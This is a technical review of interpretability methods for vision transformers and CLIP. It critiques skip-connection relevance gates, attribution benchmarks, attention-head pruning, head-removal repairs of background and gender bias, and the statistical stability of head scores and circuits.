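Buratti and colleagues intend β_main to be small when a block mostly passes its input through. But if O^l includes the skipped signal, a block that adds nothing has O^l = O^(l−1), so the formula gives a β_main of 1/2 instead of 0. At block 2 of the example, β_main is 4 / (4 + 3) = 4/7, although head B added only 1 of the 4.

The paper describes O^l as the block's output and uses O^(l−1) for the skip path, which is consistent only if O^l includes the skipped signal. If O^l were only what block l adds, a block that adds nothing would correctly get 0, but O^(l−1) would be only what the previous block added, not everything the skip path carries. Block 2 would then get 1 / (1 + 2) = 1/3, which is still not 1/4. Buratti and colleagues plan to release their code only after publication, so for now readers can infer the definition they used only from the text.

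Replacing O^l with the difference O^l − O^(l−1) in both places in the formula would solve the problem. This is how Otsuki and colleagues define the layer's part, and it gives 0 for a block that adds nothing and 1/4 at block 2. The table shows how much of a logit of 4 each rule credits to the last block's head, with O^l taken as the full output for GradSkip:

| Rule | Head adds 1 to 3 | Head adds 0 to 4 | Head adds −1 to 5 |
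|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout's fixed half | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Proportional rule | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Absolute sizes (Otsuki and colleagues) | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| GradSkip's gate | 2.29 | 2 | 1.78 |

GradSkip's numbers are much closer to rollout's than to those of the other two rules. This would happen in any block that changes its input only slightly. If the output is 10 per cent larger than the input in every entry, β_main is 0.52. For β_main to reach 0.9, the gradient-weighted output would have to be nine times the gradient-weighted input. Viespoli and Nanni found that every block of DINOv2 barely changes the direction of its tokens, so this kind of gate may stay close to 0.5 there unless the tokens' lengths change a lot.

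The gate is also a single number for all patches in a block. Buratti and colleagues motivate it by noting that a block can leave some tokens almost unchanged while strongly transforming others, but a shared number cannot represent that difference. It also cannot separate the skip connection around attention from the one around the MLP.

The starting relevance in the published formula is also undefined for a standard ViT. The logit depends on the last block's output only through the class token, so the gradients of the patch tokens there are all zero. Chefer and colleagues mention the same obstacle in adapting Grad-CAM to ViTs. Once GradSkip discards the class token, the formula divides zero by zero. The experiments presumably used tokens from an earlier point, such as before the last attention layer, or a model that averages its patch tokens.

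### Insertion, deletion and the pointing game

Buratti and colleagues compared GradSkip with other methods mainly on two tests of heat maps. The first combines two curves, which *Learn to Rank* (2026) defines as follows:

- **Deletion:** remove pixels from the image, starting with the highest-scoring, and plot the probability of the class. A good map makes it fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is better.
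- **Insertion:** start from a blank image, add pixels in the same order, and plot the probability again. A good map makes it rise quickly, so a large area is better.

The insertion–deletion score is the insertion area minus the deletion area. For example, areas of 0.60 and 0.15 give a score of 0.45. The score depends partly on what replaces the missing pixels, such as the mean colour, black or random values.

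The pointing game checks whether the single highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, and reports the fraction of images for which it does. On 5,000 ImageNet images, ViT-Base gave these results:

| Method | Insertion–deletion, mean fill | Black fill | Random fill | Pointing game | Billions of operations per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.868 | 69 |
| MUTEX | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.861 | 1,003 |
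| TIS | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.823 | 17,809 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.768 | 378 |
| AttnLRP | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.484 | 67 |

MUTEX, an earlier method by four of the same researchers, generates masks by treating the attention maps of all layers as one connected network. TIS perturbs the patch tokens before they enter the first block. GradSkip's clearest advantage is that it needs about a fourteenth as much computation as MUTEX. Its lead of 0.007 in the pointing game corresponds to about 35 of the 5,000 images and could be due to chance. On DeiT-Base, MUTEX was slightly ahead in the pointing game (0.837 to 0.831), while GradSkip led on insertion–deletion with mean fill (0.47 to 0.44).

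Pointing scores are hard to compare between papers. Nishankar and colleagues report 0.78 for AttnLRP on a ViT-B, while Buratti and colleagues report 0.484, but the two papers use different images, object outlines and implementations.

### Which part of the method earns the score

Buratti and colleagues varied the settings for the head weights and measured the insertion–deletion score with mean fill:

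| Head weights | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.45 |
| No filtering of heads with low gradient scores | 0.37 |
| Attention sparsity alone | 0.33 |
| Gradients alone | 0.35 |

The head weights therefore strongly affect the heat map. Every other setting tested scored below MUTEX's 0.43, so GradSkip's lead also depends on the chosen values. No experiment varied the gates. One way to test their effect would be to keep the head weights and set β_main to 1/2 in every block. If the score stayed at 0.45, the gates would have contributed nothing to it.

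Otsuki and colleagues tested the skip rule separately on a ResNet-50. The insertion–deletion score was 0.510 when they sent all relevance through the layers wherever the skip carried its input unchanged, 0.517 when they split relevance equally at every skip, and 0.545 when they split it by absolute size. This is reasonable evidence that the choice of rule can improve a heat map.

Otsuki and colleagues also rounded the values in the finished map to a small number of levels, which raised the score from 0.376 to 0.510. This gain of 0.134 is almost four times the largest difference between the skip rules, even though rounding doesn't change how credit is divided inside the network.

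For ViTs, the closest thing to such a test comes from Wu and colleagues, who used heat maps from ViT-B to separate objects from backgrounds. With the matrices combined over all layers but without the transformation weights, 76.30 per cent of pixels were correct. Adding the length ratio raised this to 77.50 per cent, and adding the direction factor raised it to 78.22 per cent. Both additions change how much credit goes to attention and how that credit is divided among tokens, so the gains can't be assigned to the skip rule.

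Chefer and colleagues found that using only the last block's attention scores lowered pixel accuracy only slightly, from 79.70 per cent for the full method to 78.32 per cent. The last block's map doesn't depend on how credit is divided at earlier skip connections, so the method can reach most of its accuracy without dividing credit there.

### Why a better heat map does not validate the gate

Insertion, deletion and the pointing game depend only on the order of the pixels, and many different gates can produce the same order. For example, suppose an image has two patches with relevance 0.8 and 0.2 after some block, and sending all of it through attention would give 0.6 and 0.4. The patches get 0.8 and 0.2 with β_main = 0, 0.7 and 0.3 with β_main = 1/2, and 0.6 and 0.4 with β_main = 1. The first patch ranks higher every time, so all three gates get identical scores on these metrics, even though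 they send all, half and none of the relevance through the skip connection.

Nishankar and colleagues found a similar problem in real networks. They applied AttnLRP to ViTs with windowed attention and other newer designs, without adding rules for the operations that reduce resolution. The total relevance fell to zero on four of the five networks and grew to about three times the logit on the fifth. The maps still scored between 0.80 and 0.98 in the pointing game, which checks only whether a map's highest pixel is on the object. That can happen even when the map's values sum to zero.

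The objects in the test images are mostly large and central. A fixed bright spot in the middle, which depends on neither the image nor the network, scored very well in the pointing game. It also beat every real method on two other measures of overlap with the object.

A method can produce good maps without correctly accounting for every layer. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri and colleagues improved an attribution method called DecompX by starting it at each layer in the second half of the network and adding up the resulting maps. The "skip" in the name refers to leaving out early layers, not to skip connections. This did better than tracing credit through the whole network, even though it doesn't specify how to treat skip connections in the first half. *Learn to Rank* goes further and trains a model to produce maps that score well on insertion and deletion, without any assumptions about how the classifier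 behaves.

The tests also have weaknesses in ViTs. Mehri and colleagues found that random maps did well on insertion, because a ViT can often recognise an object from a random selection of patches. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) used 6,000 explanations and nine ways of filling in missing pixels, and found that the ranking of methods by deletion on a ViT depended too much on the fill to be reliable. Insertion was somewhat more stable. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) adds that a classifier may use the background, in which case a test based on the object's position penalises a faithful map.

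Testing whether a gate measures the importance of a skip connection requires changing the network, not just the image. One could compute β_main for every block, then delete the block or cut its skip, and compare the effects with the gates. The published formula fails this test on block 2 of the example. It gives a gate of 4/7, which ranks head B above the skip, but removing head B lowers the logit by 1, while cutting the skip lowers it by 3.

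## Pruning heads and repairing predictions

Researchers also test head scores by deleting heads. In pruning, they delete the heads with the lowest scores, usually retrain the rest of the network, and measure how much accuracy remains. In repair, they delete the heads they think cause a particular kind of mistake, such as labelling a bird by the water behind it, and leave all other weights unchanged. Repair therefore tests what the deleted heads were doing in the original network, while pruning tests what a network can learn to do without.

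### Pruning with and without retraining

The idea of pruning attention heads comes from work on language models. Voita and colleagues found in 2019 that specialised heads contribute most to the model's output and the rest can be removed. Kadem and Zheng also interpret that year's head-removal experiments as evidence of both specialisation and massive redundancy.

Pruning without retraining is a fairly direct way to compare scores. One deletes heads from the lowest score upwards and plots accuracy against the fraction deleted. With a better score, accuracy stays high for longer. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) did this for the language model BERT. Ranking heads by how much of the output it attributed to their attention weights worked much better than ranking them by the effect of removing each one alone, and about as well as a gradient score. The regressions on random removals showed that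 single removals are a poor guide to joint removals in image models too.

In the example network, keeping only head B leaves the logit at 4, while keeping only head A gives 3, so B is the head to keep without retraining. But if the rest of the network is retrained, it can learn to multiply A's output by 1.5, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. Either head can then be kept, although the two behaved quite differently in the original network.

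### Keeping 6 heads out of 144

*Pruning as a Lens* applies a pruning method called SAPER to DINOv2, whose ViT-S has 72 heads and whose ViT-B has 144. Every head gets a trainable score r_i. A soft version of "keep the top k" turns the scores into multipliers between 0 and 1:

p_i = Lap((b − r_i) / α)

Lap is the cumulative distribution function of the Laplace distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The method picks b so that the multipliers add up to k, and α is a negative number that moves towards zero during training. Suppose k = 1 and two heads have scores of 1 and 0, so that b = 0.5. With α = −0.5, the multipliers are about 0.82 and 0.18, and training can still reverse the order. With α = −0.1, they are about 0.997 and 0.003, and the choice is almost final.

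After this stage, the researchers kept the top k heads and continued training. On ImageNet, they froze the attention weights, because training them usually made results worse, and trained the rest of the network, including the MLPs. In the distillation version, they trained the pruned network to match the internal states of the original DINOv2 and used a linear classifier on top to predict the labels.

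They compared SAPER with three simpler ways of choosing heads. One is a learned mask, which multiplies each head's output by its own trainable number and uses penalties to push these numbers towards 0 or 1 and their sum towards k. The others keep the heads with the largest activations, or a random set. ViT-B with distillation gave these accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent:

| How the heads were chosen | 6 heads | 12 heads | 24 heads | 48 heads |
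|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPER | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| Simple learned mask | 74.1 | 78.5 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Largest activations | 68.2 | 71.2 | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| Random | 62.5 | 68.3 | 72.7 | 77.4 |

The full network, fine-tuned on the labels, reached 84.1 per cent. The smallest networks have six heads across 12 layers, so at least half of their layers have no attention left. Surprisingly, such a network still classifies three-quarters of ImageNet correctly, and one with six random heads reaches 62.5 per cent. Choosing the heads well therefore adds about 13 points, and much of the accuracy comes from the retrained remainder of the network.

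SAPER has no clear advantage over the simple mask. It is 1.3 points ahead with six heads and 3 points behind with 12, where its runs had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The table is good evidence for learning which heads to keep, but the choice between the two learning methods doesn't matter much.

The finding that six heads are enough also depends on training the pruned ViT-B to imitate the original model. When trained on ImageNet's labels instead, the pruned model reached only 58.8 per cent with six heads and needed 24 to reach 74.8 per cent.

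Deleting 96 per cent of the heads cuts computation by only about 35 per cent, from 46 to 30 billion operations per image, because the MLPs remain. Jacobs and colleagues' two-block copy of DINOv2 also has 24 heads and scored slightly higher than SAPER did with 24 (81.2 per cent), but it reuses its heads at every step and needs almost twice as much computation.

### Router heads

To find out what kinds of heads survive, *Pruning as a Lens* turns each head's attention between patches into a picture called a Laplace map. Let A_mn be the average of the attention from patch m to patch n and from n to m. The method looks for ways to give every patch a number x_m that keep

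½ Σ_m Σ_n A_mn (x_m − x_n)²

small without giving all patches the same number. Patches that attend strongly to each other then end up with similar numbers. The three best solutions, which are eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian, become the red, green and blue channels of the picture. Many heads produce pictures that trace an object or separate it from its background.

Other heads give the same colour to all but a few isolated patches. The researchers call these router heads. A head counts as a router if its map is nearly uniform on at least 75 per cent of 50,000 images. A map is nearly uniform if, in all three channels, at least 96 per cent of the 256 patches lie within 0.1 of the most common value on a scale from 0 to 1. By this rule, 11 heads in ViT-S and 17 in ViT-B are routers, most of them in the first two layers.

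The name reflects a hypothesis, which is that these heads act as bottlenecks that gather context from across the image and pass it on. As a test, the researchers trained linear classifiers to recognise the image from a single token of the last layer:

| Token given to the classifier | ViT-S (%) | ViT-B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlying patch in a router map | 37.7 | 54.8 |
| Patch from the uniform part of the same map | 41.2 | 47.7 |
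| Patch with the longest vector | 43.8 | 71.7 |
| Class token | 71.1 | 78.0 |

The outlying patches hold more information about the whole image than ordinary ones in ViT-B, but less in ViT-S. In both models, the patches with the longest vectors hold more.

The formula gives a further reason for doubt. Take three patches, with a link of 1 between the first two and links of 0.1 from each of these to the third. The best solution gives the first two patches a value of 1 and the third a value of −2, so the patch that stands out is the one with the *weakest* links. A hub with strong links to all the others would be expensive to separate from them and would not stand out. An outlying patch is therefore one that exchanges little attention with other patches in that head, which is an odd property for a router. (The maps leave out the class token, so such a patch could still exchange information with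 that.)

The pattern also holds in the version of DINOv2 with registers, which are extra tokens where the network can store information about the whole image. In that version, the rule picks out 8 heads in ViT-S and 21 in ViT-B. It is still unclear what these heads do. Their survival in pruned networks doesn't settle the question, because a random choice of 24 of ViT-B's heads would include about three routers.

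### The same head in a smaller network

The researchers then removed single heads from networks they had already pruned. In one ViT-B with 12 heads, fine-tuned on labels, setting head 5 of layer 8 to zero lowered accuracy by 53.6 points. Networks of this kind started at an average of 64.3 per cent, so little accuracy was left. Removing head 6 of layer 11 lowered it by 31.3 points. The paper mentions both losses in arguing that router heads matter, but head 5 of layer 8, which caused the larger loss, is not one of its routers.

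The effect of removing a head can depend on which other heads remain, so the result from the pruned ViT-B doesn't show that more than half of DINOv2's accuracy depends on head 5 of layer 8. In the example network, removing B lowers the logit by 1 if A is present and by 3 if A has been pruned, although B's weights are the same in both cases. The pruned ViT-B has 132 fewer heads that could compensate for the missing one. Its MLPs also adjusted to the remaining 12 heads over many epochs, so head 5 may have become more important during pruning.

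Head 5 of layer 8 may even do something different after pruning. Its attention weights were frozen, but it reads the output of layers that have changed. The median overlap between surviving heads' Laplace maps before and after pruning was 0.73 in ViT-S and 0.59 in ViT-B, where 1 would mean no change. Head 5 of layer 8 had one of the lowest overlaps.

Repeated runs did not always choose the same heads either. The researchers pruned each model to 24 heads three times with different random seeds. For comparison, the last column gives the number of heads that three random choices would have in common on average:

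| Training | Model | Heads kept in all three runs | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | ViT-S | 18 or 19 | 2.7 |
| Labels | ViT-B | 20 | 0.7 |
| Distillation | ViT-S | 14 | 2.7 |
| Distillation | ViT-B | 2 or 4 | 0.7 |

With only six heads and distillation, the three ViT-S runs had no heads in common, and the three ViT-B runs had two.

The distilled ViT-B runs shared at most 4 of their 24 heads, yet their accuracies differed by only about half a point. Many different sets of heads must therefore work about equally well once the rest of the network has adapted. Nam and colleagues found similar instability when they fitted gates to language models without retraining them. The ViT-B runs trained on labels agreed far more, on 20 heads, but were almost 6 points less accurate. So agreement between runs doesn't show that a method has found the best heads, let alone the ones the original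 network relied on.

### Removing location heads from CLIP

In a repair experiment nothing retrains, so a change in the predictions must come from the heads that someone removed. Gandelsman and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land and water. They read the TextSpan descriptions of CLIP's late heads and picked out by hand those concerned with geographical places or types of location. They then replaced these heads' terms in the final sum with their averages. As a control, they did the same to ten random heads, five times over, and reported the best result. Worst-group accuracy changed as follows, in per cent:

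| Heads removed | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Ten random heads (best of five trials) | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location heads | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

Reporting the best random trial makes the control harder to beat. (*Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers*, which removed interfering heads on the same dataset, reports the average of its five random trials instead.) But random removal can add 10 points in ViT-L, which is concerning.

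This result may be an artefact of measuring worst-group accuracy. ViT-L's worst group was landbirds on water, at 47.7 per cent, followed by waterbirds on land, at 66.2 per cent. Any change that makes the network slightly more likely to predict "landbird" raises the first number and lowers the second. Worst-group accuracy then rises until the two are equal, even if the background influences the network as much as before.

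A more telling measure is how much accuracy on the same kind of bird depends on the background. The table gives the difference in percentage points between the matching background and the other one, before and after the repair:

| Model | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | Landbirds, before | Landbirds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 22.6 | −1.1 | 50.5 | 36.8 |
| ViT-L-14 | 26.9 | 14.3 | 47.1 | 22.0 |
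| ViT-H-14 | 32.6 | 19.0 | 25.4 | 10.1 |

All six differences shrank. In every model, accuracy rose both for waterbirds on land and for landbirds on water, which a simple shift towards one answer can't produce. This is strong evidence that the location heads carried information about the background and that this information affected CLIP's answers. It also makes the ViT-H result look better than its worst-group accuracy of 43.3 per cent suggests. But most of the differences are still large after the repair, so the background must also reach the output in other ways.

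Another strength of the experiment is that Gandelsman and colleagues chose which heads to remove based on the heads' descriptions rather than on how removing them affected Waterbirds accuracy. However, they had to know in advance that the background was the problem.

The repair changes only the heads' direct effects, because later layers still read what the heads really wrote. In the example network, this kind of edit can backfire. Suppose head A writes 2 when the background is water and 1 when it is land. Head B cancels the difference, so the logit is 4 on both backgrounds. Now replace A's term in the final sum with its average, 1.5, while B goes on reading the real value:

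- over water, the logit is 1 + 1.5 + 1 = 3.5
- over land, the logit is 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 4.5

The edit has made the network depend on the background, which it did not do before. If B could recompute from the average, the logit would be 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4 in both cases. CLIP's location heads are in the last four layers, where fewer later heads could recompute in response, and the table shows that the repair mostly worked. For earlier heads, the difference between the two kinds of removal could matter a lot.

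### Scoring heads by their use of the background

Reading descriptions works only for models with a matching text encoder, and only when someone can name the misleading cue. Maliha and Hougen, in *CIGMA*, a paper from the CVPR 2026 conference, compute a score from the model's predictions instead:

1. Take an image that the model classifies correctly and learn a mask that hides as much of it as possible while leaving the predicted probabilities nearly unchanged. The 35 per cent of pixels with the highest mask values count as foreground.
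2. Paint the background in the image's mean colour and measure how far the predicted probabilities move.
3. Set one head to zero and measure this movement again.
4. Average the reduction over many images. This is the head's score.

As a formula,

score(h) = average of [JS(q, q′) − JS(q_h, q′_h)]

where q holds the class probabilities for the full image, q′ those for the image without its background, and the subscript h means that head h is off. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and at most about 0.69. A positive score means that the background has less influence once the head is gone. Maliha and Hougen remove the 16 heads with the highest scores. For a model with 144 heads, the scoring takes 541 forward passes per image, of which 250 go into learning the mask.

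The trouble with this score is that it also rewards heads whose removal makes the model less sensitive to everything. Suppose there are two classes, and the probability of the right one is 0.9 on the full image and 0.6 without the background, which gives a divergence of 0.063. If removing a head halves all logits, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.55, the divergence drops to 0.022, and the head gets a score of 0.041, even though the balance between object and background in the logits has not changed. In the extreme case, a head whose removal reduced the model to guessing would get the highest possible score.

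Maliha and Hougen do measure the effect of hiding the foreground as well, and they combine the two effects into a ratio:

background ratio = background effect / (foreground effect + background effect)

A head's score depends only on the background effect, though. After pruning, hiding the foreground changed the predictions by 0.285 on average, and hiding the background changed them by 0.021. The pruned models still respond strongly to the foreground, so a general loss of sensitivity can't be the whole explanation. Such a loss could still put some of the wrong heads on the list, and ranking heads by the change in the ratio would be a simple safeguard.

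The word "foreground" is also misleading, because the mask keeps whatever the model needs to repeat its prediction. If a model recognises ships by the water around them, the mask will tend to keep the water, and a head that responds to the water will look like a foreground head. The score could then miss the kind of shortcut it is supposed to find. Using only correctly classified images makes this worse, because the background helped the model classify many of them.

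The rankings are reproducible, although this doesn't show that the scores measure the right thing. Across three seeds, each with a different random 40 per cent of the correctly classified images, the rank correlations between head scores were between 0.92 and 0.94. This is much better agreement than in some of the pruning runs, as expected when the network stays the same.

### How large the gains from CIGMA are

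The abstract of *CIGMA* reports that accuracy with three large vision-language models rose by 7.6 to 24.8 percentage points on three datasets of small images, and that the background ratio fell by 79.5 to 88.1 per cent. These would be extraordinary gains for switching off 16 heads without any training, and the detailed numbers are not very consistent with one another.

Papernotes' *CIGMA*, a secondary summary of the paper, gives two sets of results for the same model, InternVL2-26B, on the same dataset, Tiny-ImageNet:

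| Experiment | Unmodified (%) | 16 heads removed (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 68.0 | 90.4 | 22.4 |
| Study of how many heads to remove | 79.6 | 82.1 | 2.5 |

According to the paper's supplement, the second experiment used a fixed random 80 per cent of the data. That can't explain the discrepancy, because a random 80 per cent of thousands of images should give nearly the same accuracy as all of them. Yet the unmodified model scores 11.6 points higher on the subset, and the repair helps about a ninth as much.

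Another result in the supplement supports the same conclusion. Maliha and Hougen split the 16 heads by depth and removed one group at a time, averaging over all models and datasets. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points without the four early heads, by 0.8 without the eight middle ones and by 0.2 without the four late ones. The background ratio fell by 0.015, 0.035 and 0.018 respectively. For the removal of all 16 heads to raise accuracy by at least 7.6 points, three removals that each slightly lower accuracy would have to raise it substantially when combined. This is possible because heads interact, but it would be a remarkable finding. Until someone explains the difference, the gain of 2.5 points is the safer figure to rely on.

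The supplement also reports repairs on two standard tests of reliance on misleading cues. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy for InternVL2-26B rose from 68.9 to 86.2 per cent. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, it rose from 62.4 to 84.7 per cent. MDP, a general pruning method, reached 71.1 and 64.6 per cent. The supplement doesn't compare these results with removing random sets of 16 heads, which would be the most useful comparison because ViT-L gained 10 points on Waterbirds from random removal.

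### Gender and occupation in CLIP

Yasser and colleagues did include a random control when they removed four CLIP heads linked to gender. The unaltered model had a large gender bias, labelling 78.2 per cent of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4 per cent of male doctors. Predictions differed significantly by gender in 19 of the 42 occupations, but by age in only 7.

Removing the four heads reduced the association between gender and predicted occupation by only about 5 per cent. Most of the bias therefore doesn't depend on the direct effects of these heads, even though a single head in the last layer accounted for most of the improvement in the most stereotyped occupations.

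The random control was careful in most respects. It used ten random sets of four heads, with the same number from each layer as the suspect set. But the comparison favored the suspect set, because Yasser and colleagues tuned only that set. They tried 2,400 combinations of two thresholds for choosing the heads and kept the one that gave the lowest association without lowering accuracy.

Yasser and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity but argue that the search selects thresholds, not individual heads, and that the head scores do not depend on the outcome of the removal. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the thresholds determine which heads are removed. Shuffling the scores among the heads of each layer and repeating the search would show how much improvement the search can produce by chance. A simpler check would be to choose the thresholds on half of the images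 and measure the association on the other half.

They also do not recommend the removal as a way to debias CLIP, because neutralising a head that favours one gender can push predictions towards the other. The example network shows one way this can happen, since removing A's term from the final sum left B's opposite response to the background in place. Whether later heads or MLPs cause the reversal in CLIP is unknown.

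The effect on non-binary people is also unknown. Only 55 of the 25,416 images show someone annotated as non-binary, too few for the statistical tests, so the improvement was measured only for men and women.

### Side effects and rival explanations

A repair that beats a fair random control may still work for a different reason than its designers thought. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026) criticise tests that attribute every drop in CLIP's accuracy on unusual backgrounds to the backgrounds. They found that many of the errors come from changes in viewpoint or scale, or from confusion between similar kinds of object. If removing a head fixes such errors, calling it a background head would be wrong. Their benchmark, COVAR, varies objects and backgrounds systematically, so researchers can tell these cases apart. Waterbirds also allows this to some extent, since every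 kind of bird appears on both backgrounds.

*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) removes heads that carry misleading cues and strengthens useful features from other heads. It reports gains of over 50 per cent in worst-group accuracy compared with other training-free methods, on tests of both background and gender bias. The combination may well be a better repair than removal alone, but the gain can't all be credited to the removed heads.

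Changing the same heads in both directions is more informative. In models that generate text, negating the heads most relevant to a concept damages tasks that depend on it, and enhancing them makes the concept more prominent in the output. A head that only keeps the network stable would be unlikely to produce both effects. The equivalent test for Waterbirds would be to amplify the location heads and check whether the background's influence grows.

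A cue that misleads a model in one task can be useful in another. A CLIP model without its location heads would presumably be worse at recognising a beach or a railway station, but Waterbirds can't be used to test this because it has only two classes. Even on Waterbirds, the repair lowered accuracy for waterbirds on water, where the background had been helping, from 86.1 to 80.5 per cent in ViT-B and from 69.8 to 62.3 per cent in ViT-H.

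When Shah and colleagues repaired CLIP's errors on images of objects with misleading words added, they also tested the repaired model on images without added text. For location heads, the corresponding check would be to run the edited model on ImageNet and on a dataset of scenes and list the change for every class, because an average could hide a large loss in the few classes that depend on the place.

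## How the scores are tested and where they disagree

The methods in the earlier sections give the two heads of the example network these scores:

| Score | Head A | Head B | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct share | 2 | 1 | The head's own term in the final sum |
| Single ablation | 0 | 1 | The loss when only this head is off and later layers recompute |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 1 | An estimate of that loss from the slope at the head's actual output |
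| Shapley value | 1 | 2 | The average gain from switching the head on, over all orders |

Head A matters more than head B by direct share but less by the other three scores. All four scores are correct. A wrote 2, B would have made up for A's absence, and the Shapley value averages over the cases with B on and off.

Gradient times activation estimates the single-ablation score, while the other three scores each define their own quantity. If the gradient score differs from the single-ablation score, the gradient score is wrong. This happened when B was a spare that wrote more only when A's output was low. A difference between two scores is an error only if both are supposed to measure the same thing.

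### Predicting the effect of new removals

One test of a head score is to add up the scores of several heads and compare the sum with the loss from removing them all. Shah and colleagues tested COAR this way, on random removals that they had not used to fit it. The example network allows only three removals:

| Heads removed | Actual loss | Sum of direct shares | Sum of single ablations | Sum of Shapley values |
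|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A and B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Direct shares fail only when head A is removed alone, single ablations fail only when both heads are removed, and Shapley values fail when either head is removed alone. Which method does best therefore depends on which removals the test includes. A good result on random removals of 5 per cent of the heads is weak evidence about removing half of them, or about removing one particular head. Kim and colleagues checked how much this mattered in their vision-language models by removing different fractions of the heads, from 12.5 to 87.5 per cent. The results were steady above 50 per cent, and with rankings from those larger removals, it also took fewer heads to restore or destroy an answer than with rankings from smaller ones.

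In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (October 2026), Li, Khargonekar and Shen changed how often each of two symbols appeared in a prompt and measured how far a language model's preference between two answer words moved. They defined a head's attribution as the change in its direct share. They warn that the attributions of a set of heads need not add up to the effect of intervening on the set, because the final normalisation and the later layers respond to the intervention.

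They write the real effect as the sum of the attributions plus a remainder, and prove that the sum is accurate to within ε if the remainder is no larger than ε. The proof is short, but showing that the remainder is small is difficult. The fact that the residual stream is a sum does not guarantee it. In the example network, the remainder has magnitude 2 for head A, but is zero for head B and for the pair.

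In practice the sums did fairly well. Over 500 random sets of heads for each of four symbol orderings, they had correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 with the effect of ablating the set, and 0.76 to 0.88 with the effect of patching in outputs from the other kind of prompt. But a high correlation doesn't mean the error is small, since sums that were always twice the real effect would have a correlation of 1. Li, Khargonekar and Shen use the attributions only to shorten the list from 384 heads to 192, then choose among those by intervening on them.

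### Comparing top-ranked heads with random ones

Another common test is to remove the top-ranked heads and see whether the model gets worse. This needs a control, because removing any large set of heads may do damage. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) removed heads from a language model with 5,120 heads and tested how well it completed patterns such as AAABAAA. Removing the 800 heads that most resembled a "novelty" profile (attending to the odd one out) lowered accuracy from 71.5 to 63.5 per cent. Removing 800 random heads lowered it to below 50 per cent, so the novelty heads matter less than most.

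Ideally, each random set has the same number of heads in every layer as the ranked set. Otherwise a ranking can beat the control by favouring layers where removal does more damage. Pinier and colleagues matched only the total number of heads, so the layers containing the novelty heads could explain part of their result. Li, Khargonekar and Shen matched the layers too. They selected eight heads using prompts made of symbols, then removed them while the model answered questions about written reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the random sets.

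*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) applies a layer-matched control to vision-language models, comparing the 20 heads with the highest direct shares to three random sets. Three sets give only a rough idea of the range chance can produce. The paper also checks its software by replacing every head's output with its own output on the same item, which changed nothing, as expected.

A search over many possible head sets needs a stronger control, because the best of many sets will look good partly by luck. Li, Khargonekar and Shen shuffled the symbol-count labels across prompts and reran their whole selection procedure 99 times. The real result beat the shuffled ones at p = 0.01, the smallest value that 99 trials can give. They could run this test for only one of the four orderings, because the others had too few different prompts.

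Even a large, well-controlled drop in performance may not validate a score, because the removed heads may matter for different answers from the ones the score linked them to. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) uses three criteria to select the six heads that contribute most to a classifier's true positives (correct "yes" answers), and does the same for its true negatives (correct "no" answers). The criterion that selected the most damaging heads to remove was different for each group. For true negatives, it was the criterion based on the logit alone. Removing those six heads lowered F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, by 0.015. But the classifier lost 273 true positives and gained 47 true negatives, so the heads were evidently important, though not for the true negatives the criterion had linked them to.

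### Agreement across images, seeds and checkpoints

If a head's score describes the network in general, it should be similar on different images. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) gives a reason for caution, based on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. It splits the class score among the paths through two blocks, where each path takes either a head or the skip connection in each block. In the example network, this gives the path contributions found earlier (1, 2, 3 and −2), with −2 coming from the path through both heads.

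In the real ViT, the paths through heads in both blocks had large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled. Their main pattern also changed sign from image to image in all four classes examined. If a pair of heads adds 1 on half of the images and subtracts 1 on the rest, its average contribution is zero even though it affects the result for every image. An average score should therefore be accompanied by a measure of spread.

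Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured this spread in language models in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025). They scored connections between units and looked for circuits, small sets of units and connections that researchers believe carry out a task. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of a connection typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. For gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

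Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original one with replacement, and searched for a circuit with each. The average overlap between two circuits was 0.56, measured by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. At that level, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

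The choice of settings mattered even more. For one model and task, two versions of the same method found circuits of 28 and 10 connections with nearly the same error rate (0.19 and 0.20). The reported overlap of 0.086 implies that the circuits shared only three connections.

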